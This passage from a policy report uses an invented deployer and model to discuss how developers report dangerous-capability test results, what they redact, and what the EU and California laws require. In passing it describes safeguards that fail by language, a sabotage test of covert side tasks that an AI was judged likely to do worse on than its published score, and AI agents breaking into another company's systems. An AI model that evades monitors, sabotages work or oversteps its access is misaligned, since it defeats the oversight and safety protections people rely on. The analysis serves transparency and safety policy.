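The last row would matter most to Pellworth. In English, the filters cut Larch's correct answers from 60 to 3. In Vietnamese, they cut them only from 42 to 12, when filters that worked as well as they did in English would have left about two. A reader who had only the separate rows for language and safeguards would have expected Vietnamese to be safer, because the unfiltered model gives fewer correct answers in it. Pellworth could add its own filter for Vietnamese or not offer the language. An attacker could use the same row to choose a language, so the developer might have good reason to keep it private.

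The attempts row shows that luck alone doesn't explain Larch's failures. If it had a 50% chance on every question at each attempt, it would have about an 89% chance of solving each of the 120 questions at least once in ten tries, and would very rarely miss more than one. Larch never solved 30 of them, so those questions are probably beyond it without better tools or prompting.

The user expertise row shows how Larch responds to a novice's wording, but not whether a novice could carry out the advice in a laboratory. Testing that would require an uplift study. A developer should therefore describe exactly what it changed, because readers could easily take "novice, 40%" to mean that 40% of novices would succeed.

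This record would only partly fit into Evaluation Cards. The tasks and languages could be splits, and "correct at least once in ten" could be a metric. The safeguards and the wording would count as differences in set-up. The software would therefore probably flag the gap between 50% and 2.5% as a comparability problem, even though that gap is one of the most useful results in the record for a deployer.

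### Objections to more detailed records

The most practical objection to these formats is the work of filling them in. Reuel and colleagues say that few developers adopted earlier checklists for documenting models, partly because they had to enter the same information again in a new form. Reuel and colleagues propose collecting it automatically. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that Audit Cards would take time from evaluators who often have too little already, especially at small organisations.

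Automatic collection reduces data entry, but developers still have to run the tests. In the Larch example, the biologists would mark 120 answers for the base run and 1,800 for the whole record. The nine additional attempts at each question account for 1,080 of the extra answers. An automatic marker could do most of the marking cheaply if someone had checked it against the biologists' marks, but people would still have to translate the questions well. Testing every combination of three tasks, three languages, two kinds of wording, two filter settings and two numbers of attempts would produce 72 scores, more than most deployers would read. A developer could reasonably test one condition at a time and add the few combinations most likely to reveal a weakness, such as testing the filters in each major language.

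The rows also depend on small samples. Bordes and colleagues classify any test with fewer than 1,000 examples as small and warn that it has limited statistical power. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, so it is already small before its results are broken down. Smoothing methods such as structured regression can help with small groups but can also hide a real difference.

Results for each question would help more. Larch got 60 questions right in English and 54 in Portuguese, and the two intervals overlap widely. If switching to Portuguese lost it six questions and gained none, the difference would be unlikely to be luck (about a 3% chance if losses and gains were equally likely). If it lost 20 and gained 14, the totals would be the same, but luck could easily explain the difference. A developer could publish a list of right and wrong answers by question number without revealing the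 questions, and Every Eval Ever can already hold such data.

A detailed table can also make results look more certain than they are. All the rows for Larch use the same 120 questions, so a mistake in the answer key could affect every row in the same direction. Readers might mistake ten consistent results for ten separate pieces of evidence. If a developer published 20 language scores with 95% intervals, on average one interval would miss the true value by chance. Printing "3 of 120" beside "2.5%" is an easy safeguard, because it shows readers how few answers would have to change to alter the percentage.

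Gaming is harder to prevent. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a good test, when it shows only that they filled in the fields. An accurate entry can also leave out the most important facts. Audit Cards have a similar weakness, since a report can get full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed the test and explaining why. Chae and colleagues think selective disclosure would be harder to sustain if developers had to maintain consistency between their cards, use policies and licences. They also recommend outside audits.

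Reporting more rows gives a developer more chances to publish only the flattering ones. It could test twelve languages and publish the eight in which the filters worked best. The table would look more open than a single average but could be more misleading. Agreeing on the rows in advance is a better remedy than going back to the average. A developer could register its list of tasks, languages and filter settings before testing, then publish every row or give a reason for each one it withheld. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the June audit.

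## What is withheld, and who may see it

A developer that registers its rows in advance may still have good reasons to withhold some of them. Publishing detailed results can help an attacker, put test questions into the training data of later models, or reveal commercial information. These risks depend on the kind of breakdown, so a deployer that wants a particular row should ask which of them applies.

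### What makes a result sensitive

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns in its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that publishing biological test results can create information hazards and attention hazards. An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm. An attention hazard arises when publicity leads people to an idea they might otherwise have overlooked, even if the details were already available.

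Results by stage of an attack can create both. An attacker who saw only the totals could not tell Steady from Patchy, the two invented models that both scored 50%. If he also saw the stage scores, he would know to use Patchy for planning and find other help with production. Results by language and filter setting, like the last row of the Larch record, are more immediately useful to him. The developer can remove that hazard by fixing the filter, but a stage score stays useful as long as people can get the model.

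Test contamination happens when a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it should have to work out. ISED adds that developers can use a published test to generate similar questions for training, and concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test would reduce the risk substantially. A table of scores contains no questions or answers, so contamination is not a reason to withhold results broken down by stage or language.

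Commercial secrets mostly concern how a developer builds its models. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company removed technical details of its training and data-filtering methods, the differences between successive models, and the progress of its internal research. Results broken down by prompting method or tool can be both commercially sensitive and hazardous, because a set-up that raises a score might also help a competitor or an attacker.

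The table is a rough guide to which breakdowns raise which problem.

| Breakdown | Could help an attacker | Could contaminate the test | Could reveal commercial secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of an attack | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Language, with filters on | Yes, until the developer fixes any weak spot | No | Rarely |
| Prompts, tools and attempts | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Each question, with its text | Yes, for hazardous subjects | Yes | Yes, if the test is private |
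| Each question, by number only | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks, by language or group | Rarely | No | Rarely |

The last row covers most of what Pellworth wants to know about Portuguese. A developer may not have run that test, or may not have thought the results worth including, but it can't easily cite security as a reason for leaving them out.

### Three tiers for biological results

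The Forum's tiers came out of expert discussions and reflect its member firms' early thinking. They are deliberately cautious, so information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard.

| Tier | Who sees the information | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general field and broad method; the models and participants; a sample task; the method of analysis; the main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
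| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and elicitation |
| Private | The developer and, depending on the item, evaluators, deployers or government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

Under this scheme, a public report could still include accuracy scores, human baselines, and risk levels before and after safeguards. It should also include a sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus blacked out. Elicitation is in the middle tier only because the experts couldn't agree. Many wanted it public, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could at least publish how many hours they spent on it or the general kind of tools they used.

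The Forum has no separate entry for results by stage or language. A table of results by stage would probably count as detailed interpretation and be shared with trusted networks. The filters' failure in a particular language is a specific vulnerability, which the Forum would keep private until the developer has fixed it or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

Eight of the 18 kinds of information can change tier depending on the result. This is sensible for any single report, but over a series of reports a change in tier can hint at the result. If a developer published stage scores for five harmless models and withheld them for the sixth, readers could guess that the sixth was dangerous. The developer could avoid this by deciding before each test what to publish, but it would then have less freedom to react to an alarming result.

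Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. Outsiders need the details to check such a claim, and describing a skill the model doesn't have should be less dangerous. The argument is weaker for a model that is below one threshold but above another. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra isn't Critical in biology but treats it as High, so a full account of where the model fell short of experts could also show where it would help a novice.

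### Where an ordinary deployer fits

ISED takes the opposite default, to be as transparent as possible, and its advice covers tests of every kind. It describes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand a result without help to misuse the model. Trusted actors, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers and "system owners" may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, because they have to fix the problems.

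Pellworth owns the assistant it built, but not the underlying model. ISED doesn't explain whether such a company counts as a system owner. If it does, Pellworth could expect to hear about weaknesses that affect its product; otherwise, it would receive only the information available to the public.

Pellworth doesn't clearly belong in the middle tier of the Forum's scheme. It buys from the developer, so it isn't obviously a "key vendor", and nothing else in that tier describes it. But the Forum names deployers among those who might receive specific vulnerabilities, its most closely guarded kind of result, when the information bears on their decisions. Pellworth might therefore learn that a filter fails in Vietnamese without seeing how the developer tested it. This makes some sense, because Pellworth could stop offering Vietnamese right away but could do little with a full threat model.

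The number of customers is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each customer who hears about a weakness has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it. With n customers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each customer independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a finding, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 2% for 20 customers and 63% for 1,000. An attacker could also become a customer. A developer might therefore share the finding only with customers it has verified, or give the rest an instruction without the finding behind it, such as to add their own filter for every language except English.

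Developers sometimes withhold information even from their own employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy under which regular-clearance staff received summaries of capability reports with highly sensitive information removed. The same assessment gave Anthropic 90% for its commitment to share results with the relevant people, but 50% on replication, because the policy did not require a third party to repeat the tests.

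### What an attestation can tell readers

A deployer that can't see the withheld material can still benefit if an independent reviewer has seen it. Anthropic let METR read the full and redacted versions of the 2025 sabotage report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

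METR told readers that the cuts were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that they were justified on balance. It said the only cuts that mattered to its assessment were those about how much more capable Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were than earlier models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described the kind of evidence it had withheld there, so readers knew which part of the argument they had to take on trust, though they still couldn't see the figures.

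The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal more commercial information than the public benefit justified. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four redactions Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

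METR found the more serious problems in the public text. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees, and METR didn't think the survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

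The review also contained facts that Anthropic had left out of its report. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan of its training environments had failed on 4% of them. It also said that a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than the published score. METR did not assess whether each omitted fact belonged in the report. Its attestation covered the redactions, which do not include facts that were never in the report.

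How much readers can learn from an outside review depends largely on what the reviewer may publish. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider reviews in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They warn that stating only that a review took place could create a false sense of security, because readers may assume the reviewers were satisfied. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive material but not unwelcome findings. The reviewer would have the final say over the text and would tell readers whether any redaction affected its conclusions.

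The terms agreed in practice have been looser. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Sato, a METR employee, has listed some of the cuts to an earlier METR evaluation, including longer extracts from a model's reasoning, and says none of them changed its conclusions or tone, which readers have to take on trust.

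Most deployers get much less information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. If Pellworth reads only that external experts tested a model, it can't tell what they saw, what they concluded, or whether the developer could have stopped them from publishing their findings.

### Sample questions, held-out tests and private sharing

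A developer can show what a hazardous test is like without publishing it. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional developer blacks out the dangerous parts of a question and its answer, but leaves the outline of the task visible and gives the approximate length of the longest missing passages. The developer also reports that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the model had to write a long procedure and not just recall a fact. ISED also suggests publishing made-up questions, along with an account of how the testers built and validated the real ones. A made-up question is safer, but readers have to trust that it resembles the real ones.

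Testers can limit contamination by publishing some questions and holding back the others. Suppose they publish 200 randomly chosen questions from a 300-question test, and a later model gets 80% of these right but only 60% of the 100 held back. The margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 11 points either way, so the gap is unlikely to be luck, and the 60% is the better guide to what the model can do. A five-point gap could easily be chance. Holding back more questions would make the check more precise but leave outsiders with fewer to examine. ISED thinks impartial third parties are well placed to keep the hidden questions.

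Testers can also plant a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files. Developers can search for it to keep the files out of their training data, and a model that reproduces it was probably trained on them. Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to report whether they used canaries or a cryptographic commitment. To make a commitment, testers publish a short digital fingerprint of a file before the test. An auditor who later sees the file can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the questions or the pass mark, but this does not show whether the test is a good one.

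Confidential sharing would suit Pellworth best. Under a confidentiality agreement, a developer could give it only the filter results for its six or seven languages. Some of the tools for this exist, since Amazon's Bedrock cloud service already reports evaluation results to the customer. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the three cloud vendors it examines signs its results cryptographically, so Pellworth would have to rely on the sender's honesty, as it does with a system card. Outside experts also couldn't spot mistakes in results that only customers had seen.

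### Does secrecy protect weak tests?

McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that hid or distorted evidence about their products. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. AI developers have a defence for withholding results that those companies lacked, because some of the results could help someone hurt people. But a developer could use the same defence to hide a poorly done test.

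Critics have made use of what developers and testers publish. The makers of common biology benchmarks had described them publicly and usually released sample questions, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, could examine whether the benchmarks measure the risk of weapons development. OpenAI has also published its assumption that novices fail mainly for lack of tacit knowledge, which allows others to challenge it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute how much tacit knowledge matters and warn that safety assessments which rely on it may create a false sense of security. If they are right, a low score on practical know-how is less reassuring than it looks. Had OpenAI kept its reasoning within a trusted network, fewer people could have seen that this criticism applies to it.

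Developers can reply that they eventually publish embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. Announcing this while the gap was open would have told attackers that they could avoid the filters by getting work on those platforms. Waiting until the gap was closed was reasonable, but for those eleven months outsiders could not account for it when they judged Anthropic's safeguards.

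Restricted access can also produce criticism without publication. For example, METR criticized Anthropic's evidence on automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment partly on its own later tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

On balance, the stronger case is for keeping dangerous questions, working jailbreaks and unfixed weaknesses private, as developers want, and publishing almost everything else about how a test was run, as critics want. An attacker gains very little from knowing the number of questions, the experts' average score, the margin of error or the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The developers' industry body recommends publishing human baselines, limitations and a redacted sample question, but Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the three reports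 they audited.

Tests that a report never mentions are harder to deal with than redactions. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an appendix only as redacted, so readers know that something is missing, but not its subject. When a developer doesn't mention a test at all, readers don't know that anything is missing. Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and what legal or strategic limits prevented them from publishing results. If the developer gave an attesting body a complete list of the tests it had run, that body could check the report against it and tell readers how many tests were missing.

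## What the law requires developers to tell deployers

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers to disclose information about dangerous capabilities, but mostly to regulators or, in summary form, to the public. Only the EU law requires developers to give documents to companies like Pellworth, and those documents mainly cover matters other than dangerous capabilities.

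"Deployer" has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in everyday use. A company that builds an AI system and sells it under its own name is a "provider" of that system, even if another company trained the model inside it. Customers who use the system in their work are deployers. Pellworth is a provider, and the hospitals that subscribe to its assistant are deployers. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of general-purpose models. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others.

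### Documents for companies that build on a model

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to write two sets of documents. They must give the first, on request, to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities. It covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, help them meet their own legal duties, and include at least the items in Annex XII.

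The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the model's intended tasks, use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. It also lists the tools needed to integrate the model and information about the data used for training, testing and validation. It doesn't include results from dangerous-capability tests or any other tests. The information about data comes closest, but it covers where the data came from and how the developer curated it, not how well the model performed.

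Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts. The Code comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, where tick boxes beside each item show which of three recipients it is for: the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers" such as Pellworth. Downstream providers get their items without asking, while the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only when the AI Office requests them.

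The form gives Pellworth the model's intended uses, the kinds of system it suits, and any earlier model it came from. The AI Office can learn the exact number of parameters, but Pellworth gets only a range, so a model with 120 billion parameters looks the same as one with 480 billion. Only the authorities can learn which languages the training and testing data cover and what measures the developer took against bias in the training data. The list of languages would be useful to Pellworth because it could show that a model was trained on little Vietnamese.

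The form has no row for evaluation results, even among the rows meant for the authorities, although Article 53 includes those results in the authorities' documentation. The closest entry for downstream providers lists extra materials the developer has chosen to release, which may include its evaluation code.

### Asking for more

Annex XII is only a minimum, so Pellworth can argue for more. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories agree to publish contact details for requests and to supply further information to downstream providers within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The provider must need the information to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system and to comply with the Act.

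A request for accuracy in Portuguese and Vietnamese would fit that wording fairly well, because Pellworth's customers write in both languages. A request for how often the filters block harmless biology questions would fit too. Pellworth would have a weaker case for requesting the virology score of a version without refusals. Pellworth can't buy that version, so the developer could reply that the score has little to do with integrating the one it can buy. The Code also doesn't clearly oblige a developer to run a test it hasn't run.

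Developers can protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets when they answer, but public safety isn't a listed reason for withholding information. A developer that wanted to hide a weak spot in its filters would probably have to call it confidential business information or argue that Pellworth didn't need to know. Neither the Act nor the Code settles which argument would succeed.

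The promise to reply within 14 days covers only some of the companies Pellworth might buy from. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't contain the promise. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act, and they have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

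### What the AI Office receives

Developers give the most detailed results to the AI Office. These results concern models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable general-purpose models. Chae and colleagues note that the EU threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations during training, a tenth of California's threshold for a "frontier" model.

Developers of these models have extra duties under Article 55. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Annex XI, the counterpart to Annex XII for documentation that goes to the authorities, has a section that applies only to these models and requires a detailed description of the developer's evaluation strategies and results. The law therefore requires developers to document dangerous-capability results for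 the authorities, but Pellworth doesn't receive that documentation.

The Code's chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, turns these duties into a confidential "Model Report". Signatories give the AI Office every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks. They also describe:

- the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation
- how the scores compare with human baselines, and across model versions and test settings
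- the risk with safeguards in place, compared with the risk from a fully elicited model
- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had

Developers' reports to the AI Office include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Random selection prevents developers from choosing only reassuring samples. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the public reports they audited, but the AI Office should now get samples from every signatory with a model in this class.

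The Model Report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These resemble the expiry conditions that Staufer and colleagues wanted in public reports, but under the Code, developers send them to the regulator and not to Pellworth.

Signatories must provide the report by the time they release the model, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can provide the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version. A signatory must update the report if new tools, further training or a serious incident materially undermines its case. If it deliberately changes a model already on the market in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change.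 It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

The AI Office does not automatically pass any of this on to Pellworth. Article 55 requires the authorities to treat the information they obtain as confidential.

### What reaches the public in Europe

Signatories also publish a summary of the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. A developer can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it needs no summary for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model. This exception is sensible for minor updates, but like Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5, it relies on the finding about the earlier model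 being sound.

The invented Larch record shows how these rules might work. In its last row, the filters worked less well in Vietnamese than in English. If Larch were a systemic-risk model from a signatory, the AI Office should see that result, provided it was relevant to the risk. The developer could leave it out of the public summary to protect the safeguards. Pellworth would get the result only if it knew to ask and the developer agreed that Pellworth needed it. The developer would probably share a score for each stage of an attack only with the AI Office.

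Information can also reach the public through outside evaluators. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

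These terms are better for readers than the ones OpenAI agreed to with METR and Redwood Research. But those reviewers worked inside OpenAI, while the Code's evaluators might see only a model and its written reasoning.

### Open-source models

Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from both sets of documents. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and they must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

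Companies that host smaller open models may therefore have no right to any documentation written for them. This may affect many popular models. Chae and colleagues found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, although a permissive licence alone doesn't qualify a model for the exemption. The usual arguments for the exemption are that anyone can inspect and test these models, and that small developers might not publish them if they had to write formal documentation. The first argument works reasonably well for accuracy in Portuguese, which a host can measure, but less well for biological risk, because few hosts have the private tests or virologists needed to assess it.

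A company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, under the Code's transparency chapter, it would have to document only its own changes, so Pellworth wouldn't have to describe a training process it never saw. But a company that later downloaded Pellworth's version might get no new safety documentation, even if the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

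### High-risk systems and results by group

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the subgroup results that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It requires high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, to come with instructions that the customer can understand. These instructions must include the system's expected accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect it, and foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must also include performance for the people or groups the system is meant to be used on, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 13*.

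For a hiring tool, the groups are therefore groups of applicants, though the choice is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot. But the article sets no minimum number of cases and doesn't mention combinations of traits. A provider could give one score for women and another for people over 50, but none for women over 50.

The duty falls on the company that makes the hiring tool, which may have built it on someone else's model. That company could cite its duty when it asks the model's developer for results by group, since the developer's documents are supposed to help it comply. Pellworth probably couldn't use this argument, because a tool for working out why a cell culture died is not obviously a high-risk system. Even if it were, Article 13 would not specifically require dangerous-capability scores.

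The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The *Article 13* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and education. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 13 gives hospitals no right to a system's test results for their groups of patients.

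### California's public reports

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53; State of California, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. The report must give the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

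A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

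These reports are public, so Pellworth can read them without asking. But SB 53 gives Pellworth no right to anything more detailed, and a "summary" of results could be very short, because the law doesn't require scores, baselines, the number of questions or an account of elicitation. A developer can comply by publishing the relevant parts of a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains far more than these provisions specify. The list of supported languages would show Pellworth whether the developer considers Vietnamese supported, but not how well the model handles it.

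California's legislature declared in the same act that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. SB 53 standardises what a report must cover much more than the tests behind it, so two developers could both comply and still report results that nobody could compare.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This resembles the practice METR reviewed at Anthropic, but the law does not require an outsider to check the justification. The redaction rules also do little about results that developers never put in the document.

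A ban on false statements may help deployers more. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The ban gives Pellworth somewhat more reason to trust a specific statement, though a vague one could still be legal.

The developer also partly decides when a changed model needs a new report, because its published safety framework must explain how it determines whether a modification is substantial enough to require one. The framework's wording could therefore affect whether a change to the filters alone, such as Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology safeguards, would require a new report.

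Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so Pellworth may not learn whether its own supplier was involved.

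### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places many of the same requirements on large developers as California's law. It also requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither addition requires developers to write a document specifically for deployers.

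Illinois's SB 315 introduces requirements for auditors from 2028. An audit could give deployers some assurance about results they can't see, but much would depend on what the auditor could publish, as with METR's reviews of Anthropic.

Federal law could displace some of these state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. NIST's draft testing practices, AI 800-2, are voluntary guidance, so they don't legally require developers to report anything.

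### Who receives what

| Law | Document | Recipient | Level of detail | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Information for integrating a model | Companies building on it | Uses, formats, size, licence and data; no test results listed | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
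| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Testing process and evaluation results, with more for systemic-risk models | As above | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, through the Code | Model Report | AI Office | All relevant results, methods and random samples | As above, for breaches of the Act | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Summary of the Model Report | Public | High-level results and safeguards | No separate penalty | Published July 2025 |
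| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for a high-risk system | Deployers in the legal sense | Accuracy, risks and, when appropriate, results by group | Generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and results | $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 2026 |
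| California SB 53 | Internal-use risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries | As above | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety protocols and incident reports | Protocols to the public, incidents to the state | General approach to safety, and facts about each incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

### Enforcement and contracts

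The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to count as a large developer, though a company could commit several violations. The law sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to publish a report.

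Both laws are too new for us to know whether regulators will punish a developer for a thin summary, as opposed to a missing one. There is only weak evidence that the Code has made companies more open. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

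A contract could give Pellworth some of what the law doesn't. Pellworth could ask for block rates in each of its languages, notice before the filters change, and a prompt warning if a weakness affects its product. It could also ask for the right to end the contract if the developer broke these promises, which would be valuable because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A bank or hospital network might get such terms, but a company with forty employees will more likely have to accept the developer's standard contract.

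The survey by Chae and colleagues covers use policies, the terms that developers of open-weight models set to restrict what others do. They doubt that many of these policies are enforceable unless the developer makes them part of a binding licence. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link without proper notice, and developers often can't practically monitor people who run a downloaded model themselves. The survey didn't cover companies' contracts for hosted models, where both sides have usually agreed to written terms.

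Pellworth could have a similar problem with a developer's promises. A system card's statement about how well the filters work in Vietnamese may not be part of Pellworth's contract with the developer. If Pellworth is relying on that statement when it decides whether to offer the assistant in Vietnamese, it should ask the developer to put it in the agreement, with the model version and filter settings it applies to.
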